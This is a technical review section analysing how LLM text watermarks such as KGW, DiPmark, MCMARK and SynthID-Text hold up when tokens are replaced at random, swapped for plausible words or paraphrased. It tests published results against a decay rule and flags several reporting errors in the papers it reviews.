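All of these guarantees depend on how many tokens change, so a paraphrase can fall outside them even if it keeps the meaning. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who asks an unwatermarked model to reword the text, which produces a large edit distance but preserves the meaning. *PASA* (2026), which proposes a watermark based on embeddings, also notes that most of the theory works at the token level and does not cover rewriting that preserves meaning.

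A larger budget cannot close the gap completely. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. Christ and Gunn summarize the reasoning behind such a result. Having one good answer to a prompt makes it easier to produce a random good answer. A random good answer cannot carry the watermark, or the detector would flag too much innocent text. Any watermarked model therefore gives its users some help in writing unwatermarked text.

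## Experiments that replace tokens at random

Few real attackers would replace tokens at random, but researchers test this attack because its effect can be predicted precisely. In theory, it multiplies the average z-score by (1 − ε)^(h+1), and the most detailed published results fit this closely. They also show that schemes with the same context width can differ greatly after an attack, because some start with a much stronger signal.

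### Short texts and uniformly random tokens

Kuditipudi and colleagues had OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B each continue 500 news articles by only 35 tokens, then replaced a growing share of those tokens with random tokens from the whole vocabulary. They compared the median p-values of EXP-edit, EXP (a simpler version that cannot skip tokens) and KGW with δ = 2 and γ = 0.25. KGW used h = 1, its most robust setting with a hashed context.

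Both EXP schemes did much better than KGW. On both models, the EXP watermark remained detectable at p ≤ 0.01 after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. EXP and EXP-edit were about equally robust to replacement, but EXP-edit was far more robust to insertions and deletions.

Context width accounts for much of KGW's disadvantage. With h = 1, only 36% of the z-score survives 40% replacement, so a KGW text needs z = 6.5 before the attack to stay above 2.33, the threshold for p = 0.01. For 35 tokens and γ = 0.25, that requires a green share of 73%. At δ = 2 the average green share cannot exceed 71%, even if the model finds every token in the vocabulary equally plausible, so the average KGW text goes undetected after the attack. EXP does not hash the context, so 60% of its evidence survives the same attack.

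### AUC on texts of 260 tokens

Wu and colleagues tested DiPmark on longer texts and reported AUC. Their scheme orders the vocabulary using the key, with the red tokens first, and lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. It then removes the probability in the first stretch of length α, doubles it in the last stretch of the same length and leaves the middle unchanged. A larger α moves more probability and gives a stronger watermark. At the maximum, α = 0.5, DiPmark becomes γ-reweight.

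The researchers used Llama-2 to generate about 500 watermarked texts per scheme, each about 260 tokens long, and compared them with about 500 unwatermarked texts. They set h = 1 for both KGW and DiPmark.

| Scheme | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.803 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.45 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.806 |
| Scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.782 |
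| Scheme of Hu and colleagues, who introduced γ-reweight | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.839 | 0.757 |

KGW is biased and DiPmark is unbiased, yet their AUCs differ by at most 0.003 at any attack strength. The two watermarks were equally strong before the attack and hashed the same number of tokens, so the rule predicts that their AUCs will fall by about the same amount.

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the rule predicts that an AUC of 0.999 with h = 1 will fall to 0.994, 0.976 and 0.935, but KGW's measured values are much lower. The edits included insertions and deletions, but neither removes more evidence from a KGW text than a replacement does, so the texts probably suffered more damage than ε suggests. The table is useful for comparing the four schemes, but its ε = 0.3 probably does not represent the same amount of damage as ε = 0.3 in another paper.

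Detection at low FPRs is also weaker than the AUCs suggest. Under the same normal assumption, an AUC of 0.952 corresponds to a TPR of about 51% at an FPR of 1% and about 23% at an FPR of 0.1%.

### How MCMARK works

The most informative experiment compares MCMARK with six other unbiased settings. Chen and colleagues designed MCMARK to get more evidence from each token than a green list does. It divides the vocabulary into l equal segments, called channels, normally with l = 20. At each step, the generator uses the key and the preceding tokens to pick one segment at random, then multiplies that segment's probability by l, up to 100%. With l = 20, a segment with 3% of the probability rises to 60%, and one with 5% or more rises to 100%. Any remaining probability goes to segments that held more than 1/l, in proportions that keep the average over all keys equal to the model's own distribution.

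The detector reconstructs which segment the key picked at each position and counts hits, meaning tokens that lie in the picked segment. In unwatermarked text, a token is a hit with probability 1/l, or 5% for l = 20. In watermarked text, the average hit rate is

Σ min(1/l, P_i)

where P_i is the probability that the model originally gave to segment i. If the probability spreads evenly over the segments, every token is a hit. If one token is certain, the rate falls to 1/l and the text carries no signal.

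Using many segments helps most when one token is very likely and the alternatives are all unlikely. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and the other 10% is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. With l = 2 segments, the hit rate is 55%, compared with 50% by chance, which adds 0.1 standard deviations of evidence per token. With l = 20, the hit rate is 14.5%, compared with 5% by chance, which adds 0.44. Fewer segments work better when the choice is between two equally likely words. In that case, l = 2 adds 0.5 on average, because the two words fall in different segments half the time, while l = 20 adds only about 0.22.

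With just two segments, MCMARK has little advantage over older schemes. Chen and colleagues calculated how often a watermarked token falls outside its favoured list, assuming that the red list's total probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average rate is 25% for MCMARK with l = 2 and for γ-reweight, 26% for DiPmark with α = 0.4, and 33% for STA-1, which redraws once if the first token is red. MCMARK's large lead in the experiments must therefore come mainly from using twenty segments.

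### Seven unbiased settings under the same attack

Chen and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat continue web texts from C4, a public collection, and used 1,000 watermarked texts for the comparison. They then replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens. The hashed schemes used the two preceding tokens (h = 2). Each cell gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, followed by the median p-value.

| Scheme | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
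|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMARK, l = 20 | 98.4%; 8.1 × 10⁻³⁰ | 97.1%; 6.1 × 10⁻²³ | 96.1%; 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 88.8%; 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| EXP-edit | 86.4%; 0.0002 | 81.4%; 0.0002 | 78.3%; 0.0002 | 74.9%; 0.0002 |
| γ-reweight | 81.8%; 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 72.4%; 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 59.4%; 0.0002 | 31.1%; 0.012 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.4 | 78.8%; 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 69.6%; 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 58.1%; 0.0002 | 29.1%; 0.020 |
| STA-1 | 71.6%; 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 60.8%; 0.0002 | 47.2%; 0.0015 | 21.4%; 0.018 |
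| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 69.9%; 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 59.5%; 0.0001 | 46.2%; 0.0021 | 20.6%; 0.041 |
| ITS-edit | 54.5%; 0.0004 | 50.4%; 0.0008 | 43.7%; 0.0064 | 33.9%; 0.048 |

MCMARK detects the most texts at every attack strength. At ε = 0.2 it detects 88.8%, compared with 74.9% for EXP-edit and 29.1% for DiPmark with α = 0.4.

EXP-edit's median p-value stays at 0.0002 in every column because that is the lowest value its permutation test can return. The median therefore can't be used to measure the damage from the attack or the gap to MCMARK's median of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the TPRs allow a comparison between the two schemes, and they differ by 14 percentage points at ε = 0.2.

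ITS-edit's medians come from the same kind of test, but they are above the floor, so they reflect the damage from the attack. Each median is the number of random lists, out of 5,000, that matched the median text at least as well as the secret list did. That number was 1 before the attack, then 3, 31 and 241 as ε rose.

The TPRs at ε = 0.2 also don't measure how quickly each watermark decays, because the watermarks started at different strengths. MCMARK's initial median p-value was more than twenty orders of magnitude below DiPmark's. A strong signal can lose most of its strength and remain above the threshold, while a weak one can fall below it after losing much less. Separating initial strength from decay rate takes a further calculation.

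### Testing the rule on the published medians

Chen and colleagues did not compare their results with the (1 − ε)^(h+1) rule, but their published medians can be used to test it. If log p is proportional to z², the rule predicts that replacement multiplies log p by (1 − ε)^(2(h+1)). With h = 2, this factor is (1 − ε)⁶, or 0.735, 0.531 and 0.262 at the three attack strengths. The medians for DiPmark with α = 0.4 give 0.737, 0.536 and 0.246. The largest error is 0.016, and the rule has no free parameters.

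In the same calculation, MCMARK's log p decays more slowly, keeping 0.764, 0.607 and 0.324 of its original value. This difference comes from how the p-values were computed, and it disappears when the medians are converted back into token counts.

All the DiPmark and γ-reweight medians fit the formula

p = exp(−2(G − T/2)² / T)

with T = 507 tokens, and G comes out as a whole number in every case but one, where it lies halfway between two. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* gives this formula as an upper bound on DiPmark's p-value. It is slightly looser than the bound that Wu and colleagues originally used. With the same T, STA-1's medians fit the normal curve instead, and MCMARK's fit the exact binomial sum with a hit probability of 1/20. These fits reproduce the published values to about three digits, so they almost certainly recover the original counts.

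The next table shows how many more green tokens or hits the median text had than chance would produce, and what share of that excess survived each attack.

| Scheme | Excess before the attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMARK, l = 20 | 71.7 | 0.846 | 0.735 | 0.498 |
| γ-reweight | 65.5 | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.511 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.4 | 63.5 | 0.858 | 0.732 | 0.496 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 55.5 | 0.856 | 0.712 | 0.514 |
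| STA-1 | 45.5 | 0.868 | 0.736 | 0.516 |
| Predicted, (1 − ε)³ | | 0.857 | 0.729 | 0.512 |

All five settings lose their signal at the predicted rate, with every median within 1.3 tokens of the prediction. MCMARK's only advantage is therefore that its signal starts stronger. Its median text had 97 hits where chance would give about 25, an excess of 14.6 standard deviations. DiPmark with α = 0.4 had 317 green tokens where chance would give 253.5, an excess of 5.6 standard deviations. The two excesses are similar in tokens, but MCMARK's is much stronger evidence because its chance count varies much less from text to text.

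MCMARK's log p fell more slowly because hits rarely occur by chance. For rare events, log p grows less steeply than the square of the excess, so losing half of the excess reduces log p by less than three quarters.

### Where each scheme fails

The recovered counts can also be used to predict the attack strength at which each scheme's TPR should fall to about 50%. At an FPR of 0.1%, a 507-token text needs at least 43 hits to be detected under MCMARK. By the rule, the median text falls to 43 hits at ε = 0.37. The predicted ε is 0.14 for γ-reweight, 0.13 for DiPmark with α = 0.4 and 0.09 for STA-1. The measured TPRs for these three schemes cross 50% within 0.01 of the predicted ε. The MCMARK figure is an extrapolation, because Chen and colleagues tested only up to ε = 0.2.

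This comparison puts DiPmark and γ-reweight at a disadvantage because their p-values come from a loose bound. The bound requires 296 green tokens, while the exact binomial test would require 289. Only about one in 10,000 unwatermarked texts reaches 296, so the stated FPR of 0.1% is actually about 0.01%. If the attacked scores are roughly normal, the exact test would raise DiPmark's TPR at ε = 0.2 from 29% to about 43%, which is still less than half of MCMARK's.

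Chen and colleagues attacked only unbiased schemes, so their robustness results include neither KGW nor Unigram. The rule can provide some of the missing estimates. Without an attack, KGW's median at δ = 2 corresponds to 361 green tokens out of 507. With h = 2, its median p-value at ε = 0.2 should be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is far lower than DiPmark's and somewhat higher than MCMARK's. Unigram should be more robust than KGW because its green list does not depend on the context.

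EXP-edit does not hash the context, so it should keep 80% of its evidence at ε = 0.2, where the hashed schemes keep 51%. DiPmark with α = 0.4 starts 8 percentage points behind EXP-edit and ends 46 points behind. MCMARK is still ahead of EXP-edit at ε = 0.2, but by the rule, its TPR should fall to about 50% by ε = 0.37. EXP-edit lost only 3.4 points between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, so it would probably overtake MCMARK at some ε beyond the tested range.

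ITS-edit also has h = 0 but declined much faster than EXP-edit. One likely reason is that its detector searches every starting point, which gives every random list many chances to match the text well. The real list has to match better than these chance matches, so any loss of signal weakens detection more than it would in a test with one fixed alignment. A rough correction for 256 starting points, the length of the list in the original experiments, gives surviving fractions of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.76, compared with the rule's predictions of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80.

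*ChainMark* (2026) proves the rule for a watermark that checks each token against its predecessor, where the z-score keeps (1 − ε)² of its value. It also derives a "universal" breaking point of ε = 0.293 that does not depend on text length or watermark strength. This holds because the paper places the detection threshold halfway between the average unwatermarked and watermarked scores, so the threshold rises with watermark strength and detection fails when half of the signal is gone. A detector with a fixed FPR has a fixed threshold, so stronger watermarks survive more replacement. For h = 2, the halfway threshold would put the breaking point at 0.21 for every scheme, whereas the limits above run from 0.09 to 0.37.

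### The number of segments in MCMARK

Chen and colleagues say that increasing l, the number of segments, makes the watermark easier to detect but less robust. They argue that an attacker removes a token's evidence by replacing it with one outside the favoured segment, and they give the probability of this as 1/l. But 1/l is the probability that a random replacement lands inside the segment. The probability that it lands outside is 1 − 1/l, which is 50% for l = 2 and 95% for l = 20. Their argument depends on this probability increasing with l, but 1/l decreases.

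Even with the correct probability, the argument does not show that a larger l makes the watermark decay faster. When l is large, a replacement misses more often, but so does an unwatermarked token, and the detector measures the excess over chance. A replaced token loses all of its excess for any l. Consistent with this, the recovered counts for MCMARK with twenty segments decayed at the same rate as those for schemes with two lists.

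The experiments show that l can be too large. When Chen and colleagues tried 16 values from 2 to 32,000, detection after replacement first improved and then worsened as l increased. Detection without an attack followed the same pattern, so the hit rate can explain both. As the segments get smaller, fewer of them hold as much as 1/l of the probability. In the extreme case, each segment contains a single token, and the model gives nearly all tokens far less than 1/l. Few tokens are then hits, so the excess shrinks even without an attack.

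Their explanation of the initial improvement assumes that more than half of the tokens are usually hits, but fewer than one in five were in the median text above. The conclusion still holds without this assumption, because a given number of hits becomes less likely by chance as l grows, if that number already exceeds T/l.

### Layered watermarks at 10% replacement

Newer schemes apply a watermark several times at each step, with a different key each time. SynthID-Text does this in 30 rounds, and *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* extends the idea to γ-reweight, DiPmark and MCMARK. Each extra round adds evidence but uses up some of the model's uncertainty, leaving less for later rounds.

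*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) tests weakening each layer as a remedy. The generator mixes the watermarked distribution, with weight λ, into the model's original one, and the mixture is still unbiased. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 250-token texts, and the attack replaced 10% of the tokens, following the ensemble paper's settings. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Scheme | No attack | 10% replaced |
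|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, λ = 1 | 93.8% | 81.1% |
| SynthID-Text, λ = 0.8 | 94.5% | 84.8% |
| Five-layer MCMARK, λ = 1 | 95.1% | 85.9% |
| Five-layer MCMARK, λ = 0.8 | 96.7% | 87.5% |

Weakening the layers improved SynthID-Text by 0.7 points before the attack and 3.7 points after it. MCMARK gained 1.6 points in both cases. These gains are small, and the layered schemes differ less from one another than the single-layer schemes did on Llama-2.

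SynthID-Text's median p-values give another check on the rule. With λ = 1, the median rose from 1.9 × 10⁻¹² to 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. On the normal curve, z fell from 6.94 to 5.21, or 75% of its original value. The rule predicts 73% for h = 2, the ensemble paper's setting, and 59% for h = 4, Google's setting. The experiment therefore probably tested a more robust version of SynthID-Text than the one Google's researchers described, and its results may be too optimistic for a system that hashes four tokens.

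The ensemble paper has a table for 10% random replacement, but every figure in it is identical to the corresponding figure for translation into French and back. At least one of the two sets must be a copying error, so the table can't be relied on. *More Haste, Less Speed* reports very different results for the two attacks, with a TPR for SynthID-Text of 81.1% after random replacement and 51.8% after back-translation.

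Heng Huang's group at the University of Maryland produced the DiPmark, MCMARK and ensemble papers, and in each one of its own schemes ranks at or near the top. The MCMARK attack results fit the rule closely, so they are unlikely to contain errors. The fit does not show whether the researchers tuned the competing schemes as carefully as their own.

### Messages instead of a yes or no

Some watermarks carry a message, such as a user's account number, as well as showing that a model wrote the text. *MC²MARK* (Cui, Chen et al., 2026) extends MCMARK to carry such messages. For each token, the key selects a block of the message, flips some of its bits according to a random mask, and splits the vocabulary into one part for each bit. The generator raises the probability of the parts whose masked bit is 1 and repeats this over ten layers. For each bit of the message, the decoder counts how often the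 tokens supported a 0 or a 1 and chooses the value with the higher rate.

One experiment used messages of 16 to 512 bits in 512-token texts from Qwen2.5-3B, with up to half of the tokens replaced. The baselines were BiMark, which is unbiased, and MPAC, which builds on KGW. The table gives the accuracy of the recovered messages.

| Message length | Scheme | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
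| 16 bits | MC²MARK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.4% |
| | BiMark | 98.1% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 65.9% |
| | MPAC, δ = 1.5 | 96.4% | 93.8% | 87.1% | 71.0% |
| 64 bits | MC²MARK | 99.1% | 97.0% | 91.5% | 70.8% |
| | BiMark | 83.9% | 75.5% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| | MPAC, δ = 1.5 | 76.9% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 57.9% |
| 512 bits | MC²MARK | 84.8% | 76.8% | 68.8% | 56.8% |
| | BiMark | 37.2% | 34.2% | 32.0% | 28.5% |
| | MPAC, δ = 1.5 | 58.9% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 52.9% |

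These percentages measure how many bits the decoder gets right, so they can't be compared with the TPRs above. A decoder that guessed every bit would score about 50%, so that score means no information, whereas a TPR of 50% at a strict FPR is a useful result. The decoder also has no false positive rate, because it returns a message for any text, including human writing.

A watermark with high bit accuracy can also have a low chance of recovering the whole message. At ε = 0.2, MC²MARK gets 97% of the bits right in a 64-bit message. If bit errors are independent, only about 14% of messages have no errors. The true share is probably higher, since errors are likely to cluster in texts with a weak signal, but a single wrong bit can still lead to the wrong user. An error-correcting code would help, but the message would have to be shorter.

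Low bit accuracy can still be good evidence when someone is checking for a particular message chosen in advance. With 512 bits and half of the tokens replaced, MC²MARK recovers 56.8% of the bits, or about 291, compared with the 256 expected from guessing. That is 3.1 standard deviations above chance, which is enough to support a suspicion about one specific user at a p-value of about 0.001, but far too little to pick that user out of millions.

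BiMark's accuracy on 512-bit messages is below the 50% that guessing would give. The scoring probably counts a bit as wrong when no token carried evidence about it. If each of the 512 tokens carries evidence about one randomly chosen bit, about 37% of the bits receive none. The accuracy figures therefore understate what BiMark could achieve by guessing the missing bits and exaggerate MC²MARK's lead on long messages.

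MC²MARK's results for 512 bits closely follow the (1 − ε)^(h+1) rule. If random noise in the two rates is roughly normal, the probability of choosing the right bit is Φ(s), where s is proportional to the average signal. The accuracy of 84.8% at ε = 0.1 gives s = 1.03. With h = 2, s shrinks in proportion to (1 − ε)³, which predicts accuracies of 76.5%, 68.6% and 57.0% at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Cui and colleagues measured 76.8%, 68.8% and 56.8%.

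## Experiments that replace tokens with plausible words

Replacing 30% of a text's tokens at random turns it into nonsense, so that experiment can't show whether a watermark survives edits that a reader would accept. Several research teams therefore use a language model or a thesaurus to propose each substitute, and accept only those that pass a quality rule. The choice of rule affects the results as much as ε does. Replacing 20% of the tokens hardly changes how predictable a text is to a language model under one rule, but makes it nine times less predictable under another.

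### The T5 experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is in the paper that introduced KGW. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the green lists and edits the text with T5-Large, a language model trained to fill gaps.

1. The program splits the watermarked text with T5's tokenizer and replaces one random word with a mask, which marks a gap.
2. T5 reads the surrounding text and returns 20 likely fillings, each of which may be one token or several.
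3. If any filling differs from the original word, the program inserts it and counts one success.
4. The program repeats these steps until it reaches εT successes or a maximum number of attempts.

The researchers attacked about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens each, generated by OPT-1.3B with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At ε = 0.1, the AUC fell by only 0.01, but the detection rate at a strict threshold fell much more, as the table shows.

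| ε | TPR at z > 4 | TPR at z > 5 | Average z implied by the two rates | Average z predicted for random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 97.7% | 8.4 (measured) | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 57.7% | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 35.3% | 12.7% | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 2.9% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The fourth column comes from fitting a normal curve to the two detection rates. These estimates are rough in the last two rows, where few texts pass either threshold. The fifth column multiplies the original average by (1 − ε)², the rule for h = 1. Even at ε = 0.7, the detector flagged 3.9% of the texts, more than a thousand times the false positive rate of 0.003%.

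The T5 attack lowered the scores more than random replacement did at the same nominal ε. At ε = 0.1, it lowered them about as much as random replacement of 21% of the tokens would have. Part of the difference probably arises because the program replaces whole words but counts each one as a single token. T5 can also fill a blank with several tokens, which makes the text longer without adding evidence of the watermark.

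Passing the text through another model's tokenizer may also have weakened the watermark slightly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line break between "life." and the name "Verrilius". If a space replaces the line break, the tokenizer splits the name differently, and the detector looks up different green lists. They expect few words in ordinary text to be this sensitive, so this effect probably explains only a small part of the gap.

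They also attacked texts generated with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and chooses the one with the best overall score. Beam search finds fluent sentences with many green tokens, so it produces a stronger watermark. At z > 4, the TPR fell from 99.8% to 83.4% at ε = 0.1, almost as low as for the sampled texts. It then fell more slowly than for the sampled texts, to 65.2%, 46.4% and 29.9% at the higher strengths. The beam-search scores were also more spread out. At ε = 0.1, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lost 8% of the beam-search texts and 24% of the sampled ones.

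### Perplexity as a measure of damage

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | preceding tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each token was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Fluent text has low perplexity, and a word that doesn't fit raises it.

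In the T5 experiment, the attack at ε = 0.3 roughly tripled the average perplexity, adding about 15 points. The increase was so large because the attack requires only that one of T5's 20 fillings differ from the original word, not that it be plausible. The fillings differ from one another, so nearly every attempt succeeds. T5 proposes plausible words where it can, but if the program masks "Obama" after "Barack", it accepts some other word, however badly it fits.

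Perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality. One watermarked text in the same paper consists almost entirely of the phrase "Haley's, 77" repeated. Its perplexity is 1.48, lower than that of most good prose, because a model can easily predict the next repetition. Perplexity also doesn't measure meaning. Changing "The river rose quickly" to "The river fell quickly" reverses the sentence's meaning but leaves it about as predictable.

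Perplexity also varies a lot between individual texts. In one example, a watermarked continuation about Google had a perplexity of 4.10, while the unwatermarked one had 9.24. Only averages over many texts are informative, and a few very bad texts can dominate them.

Retokenization can also inflate perplexity. In an example from Yan and Murawaki, Llama-2-7b produced "eye" followed by "q", and the tokenizer later split the same letters into "e", "y" and "eq". The model assigned the new tokens a much lower probability than the original ones. In a 200-token text with a perplexity of 20, this one mismatch would raise the perplexity by about a tenth. Substitutes that are word fragments can cause many such mismatches, so the perplexity of attacked text partly reflects how the tokenizer regroups letters.

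### Substitutes that must be likely enough

A stricter rule accepts a substitute only if it fits about as well as the original. In *Less is More*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2024) masked one random token at a time and used RoBERTa-Large, another gap-filling model, to generate alternatives. They accepted one only if its logit was no more than 1 below the original token's. Because probability grows exponentially with the logit, the substitute had to be at least 37% as likely as the original. They stopped after r replacements or 3r attempts.

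This rule leaves many positions unchanged. If RoBERTa gives the original token a probability above 73%, the alternatives share less than 27%, so none can reach 37% of the original's probability. The program also stops before reaching its target if fewer than one attempt in three succeeds. The stated 10%, 30% and 50% are therefore upper limits on the share of tokens replaced.

Hoang and colleagues used the attack to test Sparse Watermark, which marks only the tokens that follow a certain kind of word, such as a noun or a verb. The generator must choose these tokens from a green list containing 5% of the vocabulary, and the detector ignores all other positions. The text came from Llama-2-7B-chat, which answered questions and summarized documents from four datasets. The table gives the TPR at z > 4, averaged over the datasets.

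| Scheme | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, γ = 0.25, δ = 10 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| KGW with the lowest-hash rule, γ = 0.25, δ = 10 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 91.4% |
| Unigram, γ = 0.5, δ = 15 | 99.5% | 96.9% | 83.9% |
| KGW, hard version, γ = 0.5 | 99.6% | 90.6% | 51.1% |
| Sparse Watermark, after nouns | 100% | 97.8% | 78.3% |
| Sparse Watermark, after verbs | 99.8% | 96.3% | 72.4% |
| Sparse Watermark, after determiners | 99.8% | 96.5% | 67.6% |

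In the 50% column, the paper's summary instead gives KGW 83.9%, the lowest-hash version 92.3% and Unigram 91.4%, which makes Unigram look more robust than KGW. These three numbers are evidently in the wrong rows, because the paper's results for the separate datasets average to the values above. Most of the real difference between KGW and Unigram comes from QMSum, a set of meeting summaries with shorter answers. There, at 50%, the detector caught 77.5% of KGW texts and 44.5% of Unigram texts. On the other three datasets, it caught an average of about 97% for both schemes.

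These detection rates are much higher than in the T5 experiment mainly because the watermarks were much stronger. With δ = 10, a green token's odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so the generator picks a green token more than 99% of the time even when red tokens would otherwise hold 99% of the probability. A 200-token text made entirely of green tokens scores 24.5 with γ = 0.25 and 14.1 with γ = 0.5. At h = 1, randomly replacing half of the tokens would lower these scores to 6.1 and 3.5. Only the first is above the threshold of 4, which fits the measured TPRs of 92.3% for KGW and 51.1% for its hard version.

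Such strong watermarks damaged the text before any attack. Hoang and colleagues measured quality with ROUGE-L, which compares a text's wording with a reference answer. On long answers, ROUGE-L fell by 33% for KGW, 41% for the lowest-hash version and 47% for Unigram, but by only 11–14% for Sparse Watermark. One lowest-hash answer contains the phrase "more user-frienf design". In text like this, the original tokens are often unlikely, so many ordinary words pass the 37% rule. The attack can then replace more tokens and even improve the text.

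At z > 4, the lowest-hash version flagged 6.5% of unwatermarked long answers and 4% of unwatermarked summaries, although theory predicts a false positive rate of 0.003%. KGW flagged none of the long answers and 0.5% of the summaries. The two schemes' similar TPRs at 50% therefore make the lowest-hash version look better than it was.

In *CredID*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the same acceptance rule on a watermark that carries a 20-bit message. Their watermark, with δ = 1.5, was much weaker than those above. They measured how often the decoder recovered all 20 bits across 500 texts of 200 tokens each, and computed perplexity with LLaMA-3-70B.

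| Generation method | Message recovered, no attack | Message recovered, 20% substitution | Perplexity, no attack | Perplexity, 20% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 99.0% | 91.6% | 4.93 | 5.27 |
| Beam search | 99.2% | 94.6% | 2.79 | 3.16 |

Perplexity rose by only 7% and 13%, so the acceptance rule protected the text's fluency. It also preserved the watermark, because it left many tokens unchanged.

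Recovering a 20-bit message is about as hard as passing a strict detection test, although message recovery has no false positive rate. The correct message has to score higher than about a million wrong ones. If the wrong messages' scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, close to a threshold of z = 5.

### Redrawing tokens from the original model

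Yan and Murawaki chose to redraw tokens from the original model partly because T5 doesn't support Japanese or Chinese. The next table compares how much of the average score remained on Llama-2-7b text with the rule for random replacement at the full nominal ε. The lowest-hash version uses the rule derived earlier for a window of four tokens.

| Scheme | Measured, ε = 0.2 | Rule, ε = 0.2 | Measured, ε = 0.4 | Rule, ε = 0.4 |
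|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| KGW, h = 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| KGW with the lowest-hash rule, h = 4 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Gumbel trick, h = 5 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

For the two KGW versions, the attack removed about as much evidence as random replacement would have. The model must sometimes have redrawn the original token, but the tokens it did change were mainly at informative positions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

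Unigram kept slightly more than the rule predicts, perhaps because a model that reuses words from earlier in the text tends to pick words on the fixed green list.

The Gumbel scheme lost far less than the rule predicts. It kept 65% and 40% of its score at h = 5, so the attack must have changed only about 7% and 14% of the tokens, about a third of the nominal rates. Its texts had an average perplexity of 3.47, compared with about 20 for the other schemes, so the model usually drew the same token again. The low perplexity probably means that the texts were repetitive. Repeated passages reuse the same pseudorandom numbers, so even predictable tokens get high scores.

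On Japanese text from Swallow-7b, where the Gumbel texts had a perplexity of 1.97, the same calculation gives only 5% and 9% of tokens changed. Listing these results under ε = 0.4 next to KGW's would therefore make the Gumbel scheme look much more robust than it is.

The schemes rank differently by AUC than by surviving score. At ε = 0.4, the AUCs were 0.912 for Unigram, 0.878 for KGW, 0.843 for the Gumbel scheme and 0.812 for the lowest-hash version. The Gumbel scheme had the lowest AUC even before the attack, so the share of its score that survived is a poor indicator of how well the detector separates its texts from unwatermarked ones.

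The attack greatly reduced text quality, raising the perplexity of KGW text from 20.6 to 185 at ε = 0.2 and to 478 at ε = 0.4. Each new token was likely given the preceding text, but the model doesn't use the words that follow the gap. After "The river rose", it might choose "above", producing "The river rose above after the storm". T5 and RoBERTa use the text on both sides, so their substitutes can fit both.

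### Synonyms with more or fewer tokens

When a synonym takes more tokens than the word it replaces, the extra tokens lower the KGW score only a little further. In the 200-token example with z = 7.07, replacing 10% of the tokens one for one lowers the average score to 5.73. If each substitute took three tokens, the text would grow to 240 tokens and the average score would fall to 5.23.

Extra tokens do much more harm when the watermark depends on a token's position in the text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, tested this with BREW, a scheme that divides the text into blocks, normally of 31 tokens, each carrying a 31-bit codeword that encodes a 6-bit message. The key and the block number determine which tokens stand for 0 and which for 1. A one-for-one synonym can therefore corrupt only one bit, and the code can correct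 up to seven wrong bits per block. But an extra token shifts every later token to the wrong bit.

The detector tries to realign the text by shifting all of it by up to five tokens in either direction, but this can't fully repair a text with many synonyms that add tokens. If someone replaces 10% of the words in a 200-token passage, about 15 words, and each substitute adds one token, the text is more than five tokens out of alignment after about a third of the passage. A change in length within a block also leaves part of that block misaligned.

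Kim and colleagues sorted substitutions by whether the number of tokens stayed the same, fell or rose. They report a TPR of 96.5% at an FPR of 2% when 10% of the words change. In a separate test at δ = 3, they used only substitutes that added tokens and compared three code lengths. The table shows the TPR, then the FPR.

| Block length | 5% of words replaced | 10% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
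| 15 tokens | 99.0%; 94.5% | 100%; 93.0% |
| 31 tokens | 93.0%; 8.5% | 71.0%; 11.0% |
| 63 tokens | 71.0%; 0% | 30.5%; 0.5% |

Short blocks are more likely to escape damage, but they also match by accident more often. A random block of 31 bits has a 0.17% chance of falling within seven errors of a given codeword. A 200-token text has six such blocks, and the detector tries eleven alignments and needs only one match. That gives it 66 chances to match by accident and an FPR of about 10%, close to the measured values. Without the search for the right alignment, the FPR would be about 1%.

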